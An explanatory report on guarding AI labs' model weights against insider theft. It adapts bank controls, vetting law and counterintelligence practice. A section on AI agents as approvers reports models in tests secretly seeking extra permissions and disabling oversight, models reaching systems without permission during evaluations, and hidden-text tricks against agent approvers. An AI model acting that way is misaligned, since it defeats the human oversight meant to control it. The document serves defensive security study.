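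These measures expose impostors but not spies who use their real names. The most capable states could usually get a trained agent hired at a company with basic security, according to RAND's 2024 scores. Such an agent would have a real degree and real references.

Labs reveal little about how they vet people. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin. Its description doesn't include what the vetting covers or how many applicants fail it. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend looking into people's social ties and finances, and even using lie detectors (*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026).

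The law limits several of these ideas. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests, and its narrow hiring exceptions don't cover AI labs. California, home to several of the largest labs, restricts credit checks on applicants but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets. Labs could therefore check applicants for those jobs for heavy debts, which might make someone easier to bribe. Federal law also forbids rejecting applicants because of their national origin. A lab may ask all applicants about obligations to a foreign government, but it can't use birthplace as a proxy for those obligations.

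Government security clearances would give a lab much better information, since investigators interview an applicant's neighbors and check foreign contacts. But the government grants clearances for work that needs access to classified information, so a company can't order one for an employee who will only handle its own secrets. It can, however, recruit people who already have one. OpenAI asked for a US clearance in its advertisement for a senior security investigator, according to Huxiu. Most machine-learning researchers have never held a clearance, and many are not US citizens, so they are generally ineligible.

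A sensible lab would match the depth of each check to the person's access. Suppose a thorough investigation, with in-person interviews and a financial review, costs $5,000 per person (an invented figure). Covering the example lab's 40 administrators would cost $200,000, and repeating it every two years would be affordable. Covering all 2,000 employees would cost $10 million. The 500 researchers are a harder decision. Covering them would cost $2.5 million, which a company that trains large models could afford, but many researchers could get a job at a rival that asks fewer questions.

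### A registry shared by labs

The leading labs hire from the same small pool of people. If one lab dismisses an engineer for copying files, another could hire the engineer within weeks and may never learn the reason for the dismissal. A termination registry would let the second lab find out.

To use invented figures, if five labs the size of the example lab each dismissed one employee in 400 per year for mishandling secrets, that would be five people at each lab and 25 in all. If half of them applied to another of the five labs, the registry would produce about a dozen warnings a year. Those might well be worth having if one of them concerned an administrator of weight servers.

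A registry run by American labs would not have helped in the two best-known cases, because it would not have reached either employer. Ding was leaving Google for his own company, and Alfozan's recruiter, according to AsiaOne, was hiring for a venture in Saudi Arabia.

Labs would also have worse incentives than brokerages. A brokerage that hires someone who has cheated clients may have to compensate the next clients that person cheats, but an AI lab that hires someone who took a rival's research may benefit from the theft, at least until the rival sues. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that some brokerages hired known offenders even without the prospect of such a benefit.

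A lawyer would probably raise antitrust law as the first obstacle, because a few competitors would be sharing information that affects whom they hire. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in a 1925 case about cement manufacturers, which could exchange information that helped them avoid fraud by contractors because each company still made its own decisions. But in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut off two Texas dealers without giving the dealers an explanation or a hearing. In 2010, the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies give up agreements not to solicit one another's staff.

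Under these precedents, a registry that supplied facts and left each lab free to hire anyway would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a joint blacklist probably would not. With so few employers, the two could differ little in practice, because five separate rejections look much like one agreement and the researcher may have nowhere else to work.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would also apply, because it covers more than credit. An organization that regularly collects information about people's character or reputation and supplies it to employers generally counts as a consumer reporting agency under the act, even if it is a nonprofit cooperative. A registry would need procedures to keep its entries accurate and would have to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. A lab would need an applicant's written permission before consulting the registry, and would have to show the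 applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. These duties would burden the labs, but they would protect researchers better than secret phone calls between security chiefs do.

Defamation may be the hardest problem. A brokerage that fills in a Form U5 can argue that its regulator required the statement, and it still sometimes loses. A lab couldn't make that argument, because it would be sharing the record voluntarily. California protects a former employer who answers a prospective employer's request for a reference without malice, but a standing entry in a database may not count as an answer to a request. California also makes it a crime to keep a former employee from getting work by misrepresentation, and the employee can sue for triple damages. Labs' lawyers would very likely respond as the brokerages' lawyers did, with entries too vague to be useful.

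Dismissals that could lead to disputes over such entries have already happened. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, describes the alleged offense as mishandling confidential information. Under a registry modeled on Form U5, OpenAI would have written the explanation that every other lab read. Another lab could not tell from an entry reading "discharged, mishandled confidential information" whether the person was a thief or had taken a safety concern to an outsider.

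A registry could reduce this risk by accepting only reports of specific acts, backed by evidence, such as copying named files to a personal account, and by letting the person reply before the entry goes live. It would also need someone other than the labs to settle disputes. Brokerages have FINRA for this, although the Wells Fargo complaints show that even FINRA may hear about bad entries only after they have done damage. Without a law that required reports and protected honest ones, a lab that joined would take on legal risk mainly for the benefit of its competitors.

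Asking former employers directly avoids much of this trouble. A lab can ask each finalist to sign a release that lets former employers answer a few fixed questions, such as whether they ever found that the person had copied confidential files without permission. An employer that reports only its own dealings with a person generally falls outside the credit-reporting rules, and a reply to a specific request has better protection from defamation claims than a database entry. Many former employers still refuse to answer. A refusal alone is poor grounds for rejecting an applicant, but it may justify a longer conversation with them and a few more reference calls before the lab gives them access to its model weights.

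## Requiring more than one person for dangerous actions

Screening can't identify everyone who will steal, and some people decide to steal only after years in the job. Banks therefore arrange their riskiest work so that a dishonest employee can't finish it alone. They use two methods, segregation of duties and dual control, which work and fail in different ways.

Under segregation of duties, one employee approves a loan, another pays out the money and a third checks the accounts, perhaps days later and in another building. If one makes a false entry, it won't match the records the others keep, so they don't have to watch each other.

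Dual control means that a single action can't happen unless two authorized people take part, as when two people each hold one of a vault's two combinations. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, calls the vault arrangement "joint custody" and uses "dual control" for one person verifying or approving another's work. Most people outside banking use "dual control" for both. The distinction is useful because the two people who hold the combinations are equally responsible for what is in the vault, while an approver can easily assume that the requester has already done the checking.

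Segregation of duties mostly helps a bank discover theft, while dual control mostly helps prevent it. Dual control is therefore more important for model weights, whose theft is irreversible.

### A large payment, step by step

Suppose a company asks its bank to send $20 million to a supplier. A clerk confirms the request by calling the company on a number the bank already has. The clerk then enters the amount and the supplier's account number into the payment system, which holds the payment. A second employee compares the entry with the original request and approves it. For a sum this large, many banks also require a manager's approval. The system then releases the money. The next morning, an accountant who had no part in the payment reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's records with a statement from the institution that moved the money.

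The bank forbids certain combinations of these jobs:

- Whoever enters a payment may not approve it, or they could invent a supplier and pay themselves.
- Whoever approves or releases payments may not reconcile the accounts, or they could explain away the missing money.
- Whoever maintains the list of suppliers' account numbers may not enter or approve payments, or they could substitute an account of their own.
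- The technicians who run the payment system may not start payments or correct data. The FDIC's examiners accept exceptions only when the work would otherwise be seriously delayed, and managers should approve them.

The rule for technicians is the most relevant to AI labs, because the administrators of the servers that hold model weights are also technicians. They run the system, so they don't need to break into it from outside.

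Some bank actions require a second person and a later check by a third. For example, when two employees lift a hold on a dormant account, the system prints an exception report, which someone who wasn't involved should review. Mandatory leave is also a check on these employees.

### Barings: one person in both jobs

In 1992 Barings, a British merchant bank, sent Nick Leeson to Singapore to run the settlement office of its futures business. A settlement office confirms trades, pays what the bank owes on them and records the results, so it would normally discover a trader's hidden losses. Leeson was soon running the trading as well. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888 and had a programmer change the software so that most reports to London left the account out.

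Barings collapsed on February 26, 1995. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated and published its report that July. The report put the bank's hidden losses at £208 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million by February 27, more than its entire capital.

Barings had been warned about its Singapore office. In March 1992 a senior manager there wrote to London that the office's confused reporting lines could be disastrous. In 1994 the bank's own auditors pointed out that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both trading and settlement. They recommended that he stop supervising the settlement staff and signing off reconciliations, but he still ran both operations when the bank failed. London also kept sending him the money he asked for without checking his requests against clients' trades. That check might have exposed him even though he controlled the records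 in Singapore.

The Board of Banking Supervision blamed Barings' collapse on a failure of the most basic controls. Singapore's inspectors were harsher, concluding that the bank's managers had probably been grossly negligent or willfully blind if they really hadn't known about account 88888.

### Société Générale: alerts that nobody pursued

Société Générale, a large French bank, kept trading and settlement separate. Jérôme Kerviel had worked in one of the departments that processed and checked trades before he became a junior trader in Paris in 2005, so he knew what its staff looked for. He made huge bets on stock indexes and entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the risk. When a fictitious trade was about to come up for confirmation, he canceled it and entered another.

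By January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel's bets at Société Générale amounted to about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. Once it had closed them, the bank had lost €4.9 billion on his trading.

The bank's internal inspectors counted about 75 alerts that its controls had raised over Kerviel's trades, and reported in 2008 that control staff had mostly followed their procedures. When staff asked Kerviel for an explanation, he gave one, sometimes with a forged email, and they closed the query even when the explanation was implausible. Their procedures didn't require them to check it with anyone else, and several departments each saw only a few of the alerts. Eurex, a derivatives exchange, also questioned his trading in the fall of 2007, and the bank based its reply on what he said.

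France's Banking Commission fined Société Générale €4 million for serious deficiencies in its internal controls. In 2016 an appeals court in Versailles reduced the damages that former trader Jérôme Kerviel owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million, because the bank's own failures had contributed to the loss.

An AI lab could repeat either failure. It could let one administrator both export weights and maintain the export logs, as Barings did with trades. Or it could separate the two jobs but close each alert after asking only the administrator about it. To avoid Société Générale's mistake, the lab should require whoever investigates an alert to confirm the administrator's explanation with a source the administrator doesn't control, such as the person who supposedly needed the copy.

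### Which actions on weights need a second person

Stealing weights takes several steps on computers, so a lab can use both methods. Most of an administrator's daily work, such as replacing a failed disk, doesn't help a thief much, but the actions in this table do. The approvers listed are suggestions, and the rule on full copies follows RAND's level 3.

| Action | What a thief gains | Who should approve it |
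|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to another server | A copy where the protection may be weaker | Someone from another team; for a full copy, also a senior executive such as the head of security |
| Exporting weights from the protected network | A permanent copy outside the lab's control | Security staff and a senior executive, after a delay |
| Changing access rights | Access for the thief or an accomplice | Someone outside the requester's team who gains no access from the change |
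| Disabling or editing logs | A way to hide everything else | Security staff who can't reach the weights |

The software that enforces these rules needs the same protection. Leeson kept his losses out of reports by having the reporting program changed. An administrator who can single-handedly edit the approval system can approve anything. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to such code, and warns about features that let a programmer force a change through without review.

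Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version of two-person approval. An employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must authorize the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. Requiring a second person also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval.

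The choice of the second person matters. Anthropic describes the step as peer review, which doesn't specify whether the approver can be someone who sits next to the requester. A colleague on the same team understands the request best but also has the strongest reasons to approve it as a favor, and a subordinate may be afraid to refuse. At Barings, the settlement staff who might have questioned Leeson's trades worked for him. A lab can avoid much of this problem by having the system pick the approver at random from a trained group outside the requester's team. RAND would also have security staff review every sensitive action before it goes ahead, even if this causes a significant delay.

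The number of people who can make requests matters too. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. So at least half of the example lab's 40 administrators could no longer copy the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

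Limits on outgoing data are the backup if approval fails and a thief gets permission to work on the servers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put preliminary limits in place and expected to tighten them until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult. It also said that setting them up had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

A lab can easily set the limit too high. RAND warns that a thief doesn't need the whole file, because a model often still works decently with only four bits per weight. If a two-terabyte file uses 16 bits per weight, that leaves 500 gigabytes to steal. At the example lab's invented limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take about six days rather than 23. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which would cut the theft to just over two days.

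RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for this file. It also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. These limits conflict, because 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A thief with one account would need almost 17 years to remove a tenth of the file, but someone who controlled all 50 would need four months. A lab that sets personal allowances therefore also needs a limit on the total that is much lower than their sum.

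### What the labs say they do

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard includes a two-person rule, but the standard covers only some insiders. The company promises robust controls against "basic" insiders and treats "sophisticated" ones as out of scope, using the terms to describe access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised. If the example lab adopted it and only the 40 administrators could get access, the standard would cover the other 1,960 employees but not the 40 who could most easily steal the weights.

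According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the exclusion was narrower until May 14, 2025, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The company activated the standard later that month. In practice, the excluded people are the ones who must get a second person's approval, but Anthropic does not claim that such controls would stop them. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some employees or systems could evidently still get around the controls in 2025.

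Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, promises to maintain or improve these protections. The company also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behavior by insiders. It recommends a much stronger standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

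OpenAI described its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Access to storage that holds research model weights requires approval from several people and expires unless someone renews it. The research network can send data only to approved internet addresses. The article doesn't specify which classes of insider the controls do or don't protect against, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's standard.

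Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends RAND's security levels instead of listing individual controls. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, and approval by several people begins only at level 3. Google may exceed this minimum in practice. It has described a system called Binary Authorization for Borg, which can keep software from running in its data centers until a second engineer has reviewed the code.

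All of these are companies' descriptions of themselves. Knowing how often approvers refuse a request would help, because no refusals in thousands of cases would suggest that nobody was reading the requests.

### What a second person costs

Suppose each of the 40 administrators at the example lab takes five gated actions a day, and each action needs five minutes of a second person's time (these figures are also invented). The total is 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, a day.

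Reviewing access requests would take the equivalent of two full-time employees, which a company of 2,000 can afford. But nobody can read requests attentively for eight hours. If approvers spend no more than a third of each day reading them, the lab needs seven approvers, and more to cover nights and weekends. Requesters also have to wait, and an administrator fixing a broken server at three in the morning will want an emergency exception. Thieves often target emergency access, so the lab should log it automatically and have someone outside the team review it the next day.

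The easiest way to reduce the time spent on approvals is to have fewer actions that need them. Many administrative jobs are repetitive, so engineers can write a program for each one, have colleagues review it once, and let administrators run it without direct access to the weights. If this eliminated four of the five daily actions that need approval, the approvers' work would fall to a little over three hours.

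### How much protection a second person adds

Suppose one person in 200 (another invented figure) would cheat if given the chance. If the lab pairs people at random and their honesty is independent, the chance that both members of a pair would cheat is 1/200 × 1/200, or one in 40,000. A second approver appears to make the lab 200 times safer.

Real pairs are rarely that independent. A dishonest administrator who can choose an approver needs only one willing person among the other 39. The chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.995^39, or about 18 percent, compared with a 0.5 percent chance that a randomly assigned approver would be willing. The administrator would still have to find that person without alarming anyone honest. A foreign intelligence service could avoid this problem by recruiting both people itself.

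Habitual approval may do more damage than collusion, because it doesn't require a dishonest approver. Suppose honest approvers grant one request in ten without reading it. A thief's request to a random approver then succeeds about 10.5 percent of the time, and the chance that a random requester is a thief and gets approval rises from one in 40,000 to about one in 1,900. If refusals have no consequences, the thief can keep trying, and five requests in a day would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one careless approval.

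Colleagues do favors without asking many questions. According to the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at a building entrance to make it look as if Ding was working there when he was in China. The indictment did not accuse that employee of stealing anything. A request to approve a routine-looking file transfer might seem just as harmless.

A lab can test how carefully approvers review requests by sending them fake ones that they ought to refuse, such as a copy with no stated purpose or an export to an unfamiliar server. If approvers accept 30 percent of the fake requests, the lab knows that requiring a second signature provides little protection. The lab should also investigate refused requests instead of letting the requester try another approver.

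### Why approval does little for ideas

Two-person approval can block only actions that require a request to a system, so it can't stop a researcher from telling a rival about a training method. Requiring a second person to be present at every conversation would be absurd.

Approval can still protect large collections of documents and code, which a departing researcher couldn't memorize. A lab could require it before anyone downloads an entire code repository or thousands of pages of experimental results. Such a rule is easier to evade than a limit on weights. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. A rule that covered only the export of the original files would not have applied to those uploads.

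### Can an AI agent be the second person?

Administrators can now hand much of their work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with whatever permissions they have. Suppose an administrator requests a copy of the weights and the administrator's own agent approves it. The log shows two names, but only one person made the decision. The administrator writes the agent's instructions, chooses what information it sees and can rerun it until it approves the request. An employee and any agent they run should therefore count as one person, whichever of them makes the request.

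An agent run by the security team is more independent if the requester can't change its instructions or choose its evidence. It could check whether a request matches an open repair job and whether the transfer is the expected size, and boredom would not affect its review of the two-hundredth request of the day. Companies have described more modest uses. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude models helped review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. OpenAI's 2024 article describes using GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions for people requesting access.

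Whether to let such an agent approve requests by itself depends on how far the lab can trust it. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply to AI a standard account of trustworthiness in people, which consists of benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over reasonably well, but it is less clear to them what benign intentions would mean for an AI system. A lab can test competence and consistency by giving an agent thousands of sample requests, far more than it could give a human approver. But a requester might still trick the agent into approving a request by hiding text in it.

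The agent itself can also be a risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that an AI model with authorized access can leak, steal or sabotage as a human insider can. In tests, models have secretly tried to gain extra permissions and to disable the systems overseeing them. The memo focuses on government agencies, whose insider-risk rules mostly define an insider as a person and so may not cover AI models. A lab whose program covers only employees and contractors has the same gap.

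Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models which misbehave in adversarial tests won't necessarily misbehave at work. But some models have already reached real systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models did this during evaluations. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. An administrator's agent would normally work under tighter restrictions, but it would also start much closer to the weights.

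Using one agent to check another may add little if both are copies of the same model, because they have the same blind spots, which two people rarely do. A misleading request that fools one copy will probably fool the other. If each copy fails one time in 200, the chance that both fail may be closer to one in 200 than to the one in 40,000 expected if their failures were independent. A model from another developer would be more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same data.

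Labs will be under pressure to accept AI approvers because agents can make far more requests than people. If agents raised the number of actions needing approval from five to 50 a day per administrator, human approval at the example lab would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time employees. The lab could let a security-team agent approve actions that are easy to undo, such as an hour's access through software that prevents copying. For exporting weights, changing access rights or disabling logs, the agent could be allowed to refuse a request but not to replace either of the two people required.

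## Mandatory leave and job rotation

Two-person approval fails when the second person is careless or takes part in the theft. Many banks therefore also require staff in sensitive jobs to take one or two full weeks of leave each year, while someone else does their work. This check can work even if nobody suspects anything.

### Why frauds surface when someone is away

Gangadai Azim, who worked at a bank in Manhattan, stole about $1.7 million over roughly 12 years by keeping money that borrowers had paid to settle their loans. To hide the theft, she extended the loans' due dates in the bank's records, so the bank expected later payment from borrowers who believed they owed nothing. When the extended dates arrived, she made up new loans to cover the old ones.

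In *Vacations*, an article for the Oklahoma Bankers Association, Zavoina (2021) argues for mandatory leave using the case of Azim, a bank employee who defrauded her employer. While Azim was on sick leave, the bank seized a customer's deposit to cover an overdue loan. The customer replied that they had paid off the loan in 2019, and Azim wasn't there to hide the fraud. A judge later sentenced Azim to two years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Employee Sentenced To 24 Months For Defrauding Her Employer*.

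Azim's fraud needed constant upkeep, because she had to keep renewing the false loan that each stolen payment left behind and answer any customer or colleague who was puzzled. The California Department of Business Oversight (1985) gave this kind of upkeep as a main reason for favoring vacations of two consecutive weeks. It also warned that the benefit can disappear if nobody takes over the absent person's duties, because questions may then go unanswered until the thief returns.

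A substitute can uncover a problem without looking for a crime. Zavoina describes a woman who had worked at a small bank for more than 20 years and handled car loans made through dealers. She rarely took a vacation, and when auditors asked about odd balances she always had an explanation. During one of her few absences, the colleague filling in asked some ordinary questions about the accounts, and the bank found well over $100,000 that nobody could reconcile.

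### What regulators expect of banks

The main US document on this practice is SR 96-37, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996). The Federal Reserve issued it after what it called significant trading losses caused by illegal activities, less than two years after Barings collapsed. In October 2025 it removed the references to reputational risk but kept the procedure, which has five main steps:

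1. Identify the sensitive positions. These include jobs with authority to carry out transactions, sign for the bank or use its books and records, and jobs that can influence such work. Trading and wire transfers need particular attention, especially if the same person also reconciles accounts.
2. Require at least two consecutive weeks away from those duties. The absence must be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The person can take a vacation or do a different job in the bank, and small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead.
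3. Cut off the person's remote access, and forbid colleagues to carry out instructions from them.
4. Have another employee do the person's daily work.
5. Document every exception and tell the internal auditors, who should also check that the bank follows its policy.

The Federal Reserve calls the fourth step the most important because it brings unusual activity to light. The third step prevents the absent employee from getting around it by logging in remotely or phoning a colleague with instructions.

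SR 96-37 is supervisory guidance, which doesn't have the force of law. In 2021, the federal bank regulators adopted rules that bar examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still object to controls they consider unsafe, so a bank that ignores the guidance needs another way to detect the misconduct that mandatory leave would expose.

The FDIC's version covers more people but is worded more mildly. According to Zavoina, its 1995 letter to banks "endorses the concept" of an uninterrupted absence of at least two weeks for officers and employees generally. If a bank follows a different policy, examiners should encourage its board to review and approve that policy and its exceptions every year. Under the FDIC's 2015 examination manual, examiners discuss a missing policy with managers, and significant deficiencies can affect the management part of the bank's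 rating. Many banks consider five days adequate because they don't have the staff to cover ten.

Oklahoma law requires everyone eligible for vacation at the banks the state regulates to be away for five consecutive banking days each year while other staff do their work. An exception needs written approval from the company that insures the bank against employee dishonesty, and the board must approve each excepted person by name. The absence doesn't have to be a vacation. Zavoina gives the example of a chief financial officer who spends the week traveling to a conference, which counts if she does none of her usual work. But messaging a colleague to leave an account unbalanced until she returns would defeat the purpose.

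### What the 2026 fraud study found

The best-known figures on leave come from ACFE, whose 2026 study also supplied the background-check figures above. From July to September 2025, ACFE ran an online survey of its certified fraud examiners. It asked each to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, covering 143 countries and territories.

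The examiners also reported which of 18 controls the employer had in place when the fraud occurred. In 27 percent of cases, the employer had mandatory vacation or job rotation, which means periodically moving people between jobs. The median loss in those cases was $65,000, compared with $128,000 where the employer had neither, and the median time to detection was 8 months, compared with 12.

These differences don't prove that leave reduced the losses. Employers that enforce leave may also have better accountants and more careful managers, who would catch fraud sooner anyway. The results for other controls suggest this explains at least part of the gap.

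| Control | Share of cases | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory vacation or job rotation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programs | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

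In this data, a code of conduct is associated with as large a drop in losses as mandatory leave, but it seems unlikely that a document alone halves the cost of fraud. Support programs, such as counseling for staff with money or family problems, were associated with losses about a third lower, even though the frauds lasted just as long. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, as one would expect if well-run employers tend to have many controls at once.

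Banks and other financial firms supplied 439 of the cases, and their frauds also lasted a median of eight months. If leave is more common at banks, some of its apparent benefit may come from other things banks do. Employer size probably explains less. Among victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees, 8 percent used leave or rotation, compared with 32 percent of larger ones, but median losses differed little by size.

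ACFE combined leave and rotation in one category, so its figures don't show which of them helped. They also don't show whether the policy covered the person who stole, or whether anyone else did that person's work during an absence. The survey includes only discovered frauds. If leave exposes many small thefts that other employers never notice, it would lower the median loss without making any theft smaller.

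Another result fits the theory behind mandatory leave. When investigators reported that the perpetrator had refused to take vacations, the median loss was $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases, and the median fraud lasted at least 18 months. But the investigators already knew who was guilty when they listed the warning signs, and many honest people skip vacations. Together with cases like Azim's, the survey makes it plausible that leave exposes some frauds, but a lab shouldn't expect it to halve its losses.

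### What leave could expose at an AI lab

Mandatory leave could expose an administrator who has to keep interfering with a lab's systems to hide misconduct. Suppose an administrator runs private work on the lab's chips and deletes it from the usage report every week. A substitute preparing the report would see chips in use with no project attached. Similarly, if the administrator had been silencing the same security alert every few days, the substitute would receive it.

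Irregular access grants could surface in the same way. At Anthropic and OpenAI, some permissions to access model weights expire automatically. If an administrator has been quietly renewing a friend's permission, it may expire while the administrator is away, and the friend would have to ask the substitute for a new one.

Mandatory leave does little against someone who copies a file once. An administrator who exports the weights in one night has nothing to maintain afterward. Even repeated copying may need no upkeep. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents over about a year, but each upload required no further work, so a colleague doing his job for two weeks would probably have found nothing wrong. A colleague covering for a researcher who had described a training method to a rival would probably find nothing either.

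An insider at a lab can also hide misconduct before a scheduled leave more easily than one at a bank usually can. Azim couldn't put $1.7 million back before going on leave, but a lab administrator who knows the date can stop an unauthorized job, cancel the friend's permission and start again two weeks later. The substitute should therefore also review the logs from the weeks before the absence. The lab could also occasionally rotate staff at short notice. Zavoina notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's manual has examiners ask about unannounced rotation.

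Mandatory leave is more useful when a lab strictly limits outgoing data, because theft then takes longer. If a theft through one account took almost 17 years under RAND's suggested allowance of one gigabyte a month, the thief would have to go on leave about 16 times. Each time, a substitute might notice the transfers, or the lab might notice that the transfers had stopped.

Even then, leave works too slowly to be the main protection for weights. If each administrator takes leave once a year, a scheme that starts on a random day runs for about six months on average before the next absence. By then, any stolen weights would be impossible to recover.

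### RAND's placement of leave

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include mandatory vacations and duty rotations at level 4 of their security scale for research insights, the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. They recommend both for jobs with extensive access, because a replacement may notice misuse and because nobody should have such access unsupervised for too long.

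Level 4 seems one level too high for mandatory leave for administrators. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and already includes software that monitors staff for unusual behavior. Leave costs much less than many of the other level 4 measures, such as shielding rooms against radio signals, and requires no new technology. A lab could adopt it for administrators well before it needs the other level 4 measures.

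Rotation is hard to combine with secrecy because every new person in a job learns what the last one knew. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment, and transfers between compartments are rare, so a lab with these rules would have to rotate people within a compartment. Annual leave is usually less of a problem because the substitute can be someone who already has the same access.

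### Covering for 40 administrators

If each of the example lab's 40 administrators takes two weeks of leave a year, their absences total 80 person-weeks. Covering them would take the equivalent of 1.7 full-time employees, if each works about 48 weeks a year. On average, one or two administrators would be away at any time.

The added cost would be lower than this suggests, since administrators already take vacations and someone already handles their urgent work. The lab would need extra staff time only for routine work that would otherwise wait, handovers, and log reviews.

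The other 39 administrators are the obvious substitutes, because they already have access to the weights. To guard against collusion, the lab should choose substitutes at random, as with approvers, from the administrators who know the systems. In the ACFE study, 49 percent of frauds involved more than one perpetrator, and the median loss from these frauds was about four times that from frauds by one person.

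The lab should suspend the absent administrator's accounts and any passwords or digital keys that programs use on the administrator's behalf. This will stop some legitimate jobs, which the substitute can restart after checking what they do. The lab also needs to stop any AI agents that follow the administrator's instructions, because they could otherwise carry on a scheme during the leave. If the substitute gets stuck, security staff can contact the administrator and record the question and answer.

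### Roles that only one researcher can fill

Covering all 500 researchers for two weeks would take 1,000 person-weeks, or about 21 full-time employees. Finding qualified substitutes would be harder than paying for them. A researcher who has spent a year on an unusual training method may be the only person who understands it well enough to continue the work, and nobody could learn it in two weeks.

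Small banks have the same difficulty. Zavoina was once a bank's entire compliance department and regularly received an exception from the leave policy. Nobody else there had the detailed legal knowledge the job required. But the job didn't involve handling money, approving loans or changing the accounts, so an absence was unlikely to reveal a fraud. By the same reasoning, a lab could exempt a researcher who can't grant access, export weights or change security settings.

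For a researcher who can do those things, the lab can have someone else take over the authority to start large training jobs and grant access to the project's files, while the research waits or continues more slowly. The researcher could spend the two weeks on a different project, since the purpose is to keep them away from those particular duties.

Training a second person for the role would solve the problem more fully and protect the lab if the researcher resigned or fell ill. However, the second person would also know the method and could leak it. For most projects this is probably worth the risk, because work that depends on one person can stop even if nothing is stolen.

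Managers will ask for exceptions most often just before a model launch, when a key person's absence is most inconvenient. The lab could postpone the leave by a few weeks but set the new date immediately. For a longer exception, it could adapt Oklahoma's rule and require approval by name from outside the project, such as from a board committee. The exception should expire after a year, and until then security staff could review the person's file transfers and access grants.

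## Running a counterintelligence office as defense contractors do

Two-person approval and mandatory leave deal with what employees do at work. Foreign intelligence services often first approach them outside work, with a friendly email, a paid consulting offer or an invitation to lecture abroad. Large defense contractors run counterintelligence offices partly to hear about these approaches while the employee can still turn them down.

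### The federal minimum and Lockheed Martin's program

A US company with classified contracts must have an insider-risk program. eCFR's *Procedures*, a page of the federal government's online code of regulations, lists the main duties. The company must appoint a senior official with a security clearance to run the program, and it must inspect its own program at least once a year. Its top manager must use classified threat reporting to make decisions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees how contractors handle classified information. Its 2016 letter to them, *ISL 2016-02*, adds that the program must be able to gather information from across the company, including the personnel, security and legal departments.

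A small contractor can give this job to someone who already has another security role. Lockheed Martin, a maker of fighter jets and missiles, has a whole office for it. Thomas (2020), then the office's director, wrote in *Counterintelligence Support to Supply Chain* that its staff investigate insiders, collect reports of suspicious contacts, support colleagues at air and trade shows, check suppliers and work with universities. The federal rules concern classified information and the people cleared to see it, but Lockheed's program covered all 112,000 employees when Federal News Network described it in 2015.

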